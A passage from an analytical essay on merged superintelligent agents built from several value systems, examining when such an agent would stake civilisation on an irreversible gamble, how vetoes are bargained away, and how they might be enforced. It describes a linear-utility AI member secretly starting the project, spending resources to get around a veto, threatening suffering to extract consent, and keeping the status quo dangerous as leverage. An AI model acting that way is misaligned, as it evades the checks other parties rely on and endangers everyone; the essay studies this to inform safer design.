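Once the satisfied member has its unit, nobody can buy its consent. Before the merger, its position may be much weaker.

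Suppose the two members would otherwise fight a war for both units, each with an even chance of winning. For simplicity, the war destroys nothing and the loser gets nothing. If the satisfied member wins, it will keep its unit safe, so it values the war at 0.5. If the linear member wins, it will stake both units on the project, so it values the war at 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9.

A merger that gives each member one unit and a veto over the project is worth only 1 to the linear member, so it would rather fight. Even if it could gamble with its own unit, it would get no more than the 9 it expects from war. It gains from merging only if it can also gamble with some of the satisfied member's resources.

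The satisfied member has good reason to agree, because its chance of getting what it wants rises from 50% to 90% if the merged agent stakes everything and gives it one unit on success. Nash's rule leads to this deal, with expected utilities of 17.1 and 0.9. Even if the members could keep some resources out of danger, they would hold back nothing under the rule. The merged agent would then stake civilisation on the project with the prior consent of the satisfied member, which would have vetoed the project if it had already signed a different treaty.

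Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that society should consider making some deals possible early, because they only work while the outcome is uncertain. In its main example, the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of total victory. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would be left with 1. If both have logarithmic utility, each values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so agreeing to take 5,000 each would give both sides fifty times that amount. Each side would still accept an even split unless its own chance of victory exceeded about 92%.

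Forethought also describes deals in which a bolder party insures a more cautious one. Bob, the cautious party, gives Annie part of his gains if private owners end up with the stars, and she guarantees him a minimum if they don't. This kind of risk sharing could make a later merger safer by giving cautious members a secure position to bargain from. But no such deal can insure against the failure of the irreversible project, because Annie would then have nothing left to pay with.

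### Doubts about the 90%

The members may also disagree about the chance of success. If each can veto the project, the linear member's estimate hardly matters, because the satisfied member will refuse unless it is sure the project will succeed or thinks refusing is just as dangerous.

With fixed weights, the merged agent may take the gamble even if one member is certain it will fail. Suppose the agent judges each member's prospects by that member's own beliefs. The linear member still believes the project has a 90% chance of success and expects to gain 8, while the satisfied member is certain the project will destroy everything and expects to lose 1. The agent goes ahead if the linear member has more than a ninth of the weight.

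If the weights shift toward the member whose predictions prove more accurate, as in Critch's theorem, a merged agent that at first rejects the project may later pursue it. When both members believe the 90% figure, the satisfied member can stop the project only if it has more than 80 times the linear member's weight. Suppose it starts with 99 times as much. Then two events occur, each of which the linear member had given a 60% chance and the satisfied member a 50% chance. The ratio falls to about 69, so the merged agent goes ahead.

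An agent that averages its members' beliefs can again take a gamble that every member would refuse. With equal weights on the members' utilities, it would take the gamble if the linear member estimated a 9% chance of success and the satisfied member estimated 90%.

Forethought expects that investors with superintelligent advice will less often have different expectations about the future. It thinks differences in attitudes to risk could remain, because even a very advanced civilisation may be unable to remove some uncertainties, such as whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. The linear and the satisfied member disagree because of their attitudes to risk, so they can want opposite things even when they agree on every probability.

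### A member that fears the worst

Suppose a third member joins that has no interest in resources but strongly wants to prevent the worst outcomes. Its effect depends on which outcomes it considers worst.

If a failed project would leave behind a universe full of suffering, the third member wants to refuse. If each member has a veto, either it or the satisfied member can stop the project. With equal fixed weights, the linear member's gain of 8 still outweighs both of their objections unless the third member considers failure at least 79 times as bad as one unit is good for the linear member. A member could well hold such a view, but the decision would then depend on how its utility is scaled, which the other members would probably dispute.

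A member that cares only about reducing suffering might welcome failure if it would leave the universe empty. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of destroying everything, and this member values the suffering in the world today at −1. If success would increase suffering tenfold along with resources, the member expects −9 from the project and refuses. If the others promise to keep suffering at its present level, it expects −0.9, which is better than −1, so it prefers to go ahead. The satisfied member would then be the only one opposing the project.

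The third member may be fairly easy to accommodate in other ways. Tomasik, who wants to reduce suffering himself, suggests that people with this goal could give up stars and planets they would otherwise have controlled if others promise to avoid computations that suffer. They would lose little by this trade because they don't want to fill the universe with anything.

They are also easy to threaten. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of someone who doesn't care about animals threatening to mistreat large numbers of them to extract resources from someone who does. Forethought thinks that if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, most of the value of the future could be lost even if people spend only a small fraction of resources on carrying out threats. A linear member that could make such a threat might get both the third member and the satisfied member to consent to the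 project.

### Does a plural origin make a singleton safer?

Arguments that a singleton based on several value systems would be safer mainly concern how it would share resources. Forethought's essay on early agreements warns that a single autocrat could impose parochial values on everyone and leave nobody a way out. Even two systems would allow comparison, healthy competition and moral trade. Anyone unsure which values are right should therefore prefer a more diverse future to betting everything on one system. Tomasik thinks a future without compromise could be many times worse than one with it.

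Those benefits come from systems that continue to exist side by side. If the members add up their utilities in one agent, they may lose those benefits, because nobody remains outside the agent to compare, compete or object, and its plural origin only explains where its weights came from.

Bostrom's argument does apply to a single agent. He says that if designers add only goals that are neutral at worst, they risk no more than "some fractional dilution of the value of our cosmic endowment". The irreversible project is a counterexample. An AI with only the satisfied member's goal would refuse it. If its designers add a harmless interest in paperclips that is linear in resources and has more than 1/81 of the weight, the AI accepts a 10% chance of destroying everything. Adding a goal can therefore change which gambles an AI takes as well as how it divides the proceeds. Bostrom's proposal may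 still be worthwhile as the fallback he was looking for, in case designers fail to specify human values properly.

Wider participation might help members provide things they all want. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* reports that coordination and a wide distribution of power increased spending on shared goals under most of the utility functions it considered. It adds that shared goals can also be bad, such as sadism or nothingness. If every member of a merger wanted nothingness, the project's 10% chance of ruin would count in its favor, and no member would veto it.

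Remaining separate also has dangers. Beren Millidge's keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop describes the worry that competition among many AIs would erode their values until all of them were identical maximisers of power and resources. Millidge questions whether competition really has this effect. If it did, an agent like the linear member would be the most likely to survive until a merger, and there might be no satisfied member left to hold a veto.

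Whether all the members have bounded goals matters more for this gamble than how many members there are. Suppose two members each have $1,000 and constant absolute risk aversion with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar. Both already have more than 99.99% of their maximum possible utility, so they refuse the project, and so does their merged agent, whatever their weights. A single such AI would also refuse, and so would a merged agent that included a hundred other cautious value systems. Adding a member with linear utility might change the decision.

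Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, point out that developers can afford to train AIs to be cautious only on low-stakes gambles, while safety requires that caution to carry over to astronomically high stakes. They studied this problem in Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The problem is especially serious for a merged superintelligence, because a member that is cautious when gambling with dollars but risk-neutral when gambling with galaxies would look safe until it was too late to exclude it.

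### Would members give up their vetoes?

A veto protects the satisfied member only while that member keeps it, and according to *Why Not Subagents?*, members often have a reason to bargain their vetoes away. In its example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. From best to worst, John ranks the toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. John would therefore veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni.

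Each could agree to give up one of these vetoes with some probability. They can choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, and the only overall change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both prefer. The essay concludes that such groups will tend to make contracts until they behave like a single utility maximiser. It acknowledges that the deal may fail if members disagree about which offers they will get, although they might then be able to use bets or insurance.

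The argument assumes that members can gain from each other's concessions. A satisfied member with a secure unit has nothing to gain, so it has no reason to sign. If its unit is at risk, the argument applies to it fully.

Suppose everything has a 20% chance of destruction from some outside danger, and a shield would reduce this to 5%. The shield would cost the linear member a fifth of its unit, which is slightly more than it considers the protection worth, so it vetoes the shield. The satisfied member vetoes the project. They could agree to do both:

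| | Linear member | Satisfied member |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shield only | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Shield and project | 6.84 | 0.86 |

Both members prefer the package to doing neither. If they can also decide by lottery, under Nash's rule they build the shield and go ahead with the project with a probability of about 79%. The satisfied member gives up its veto willingly, and its chance of survival rises. But the merged agent probably takes a gamble that it would have refused if the linear member had simply paid for the shield.

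This gives the linear member an incentive to keep the status quo dangerous. In the example, it could accept a small concession and stop opposing the shield, but it does much better by holding out for the project. Members who want vetoes to prevent gambles would therefore have to take basic safety measures out of the bargaining before they merge.

### Could anyone enforce a veto?

A veto over irreversible projects is unusually hard to enforce. Forethought suggests that two great powers could keep an agreement by growing at the same pace, with each able to see and punish the other's small violations. This works only if no single violation is decisive and both sides care enough about future cooperation. An irreversible project is a single decisive act. If the linear member starts it secretly and it fails, nobody is left to retaliate. If it succeeds, the satisfied member still has everything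 it wants and has no reason to retaliate.

The members would have to make it impossible to start a gamble in secret. They could require every member's approval before the agent commits more than a set amount of resources, changes its code, or builds another AI. Forethought hopes that advanced AI will make this easier, for instance through systems that enforce an agreement even against the party that built them. It also notes that the parties would have to rely on such systems before anyone had tested them much.

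Tomasik is more doubtful about the very long term. A compromise that members reach at the start of space colonisation would have to hold for billions of years, in AIs that keep learning and changing. He thinks it would be very hard to preserve goals that reliably, and that distant parts of a civilisation might diverge and come into conflict.

Throughout that time, the linear member would have a strong motive to get around the veto. It expects 9 from the project and 1 without it, so it would be willing to spend up to eight ninths of its resources on doing so. Members whose own utility functions are cautious would have no such motive. In its proposal for risk-averse AIs, Forethought suggests that preferences with constant absolute risk aversion are reflectively stable, meaning that an AI that examined them would see no reason to change them. If all the members of a merged agent had such preferences,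 none would look for a way to take the gamble.
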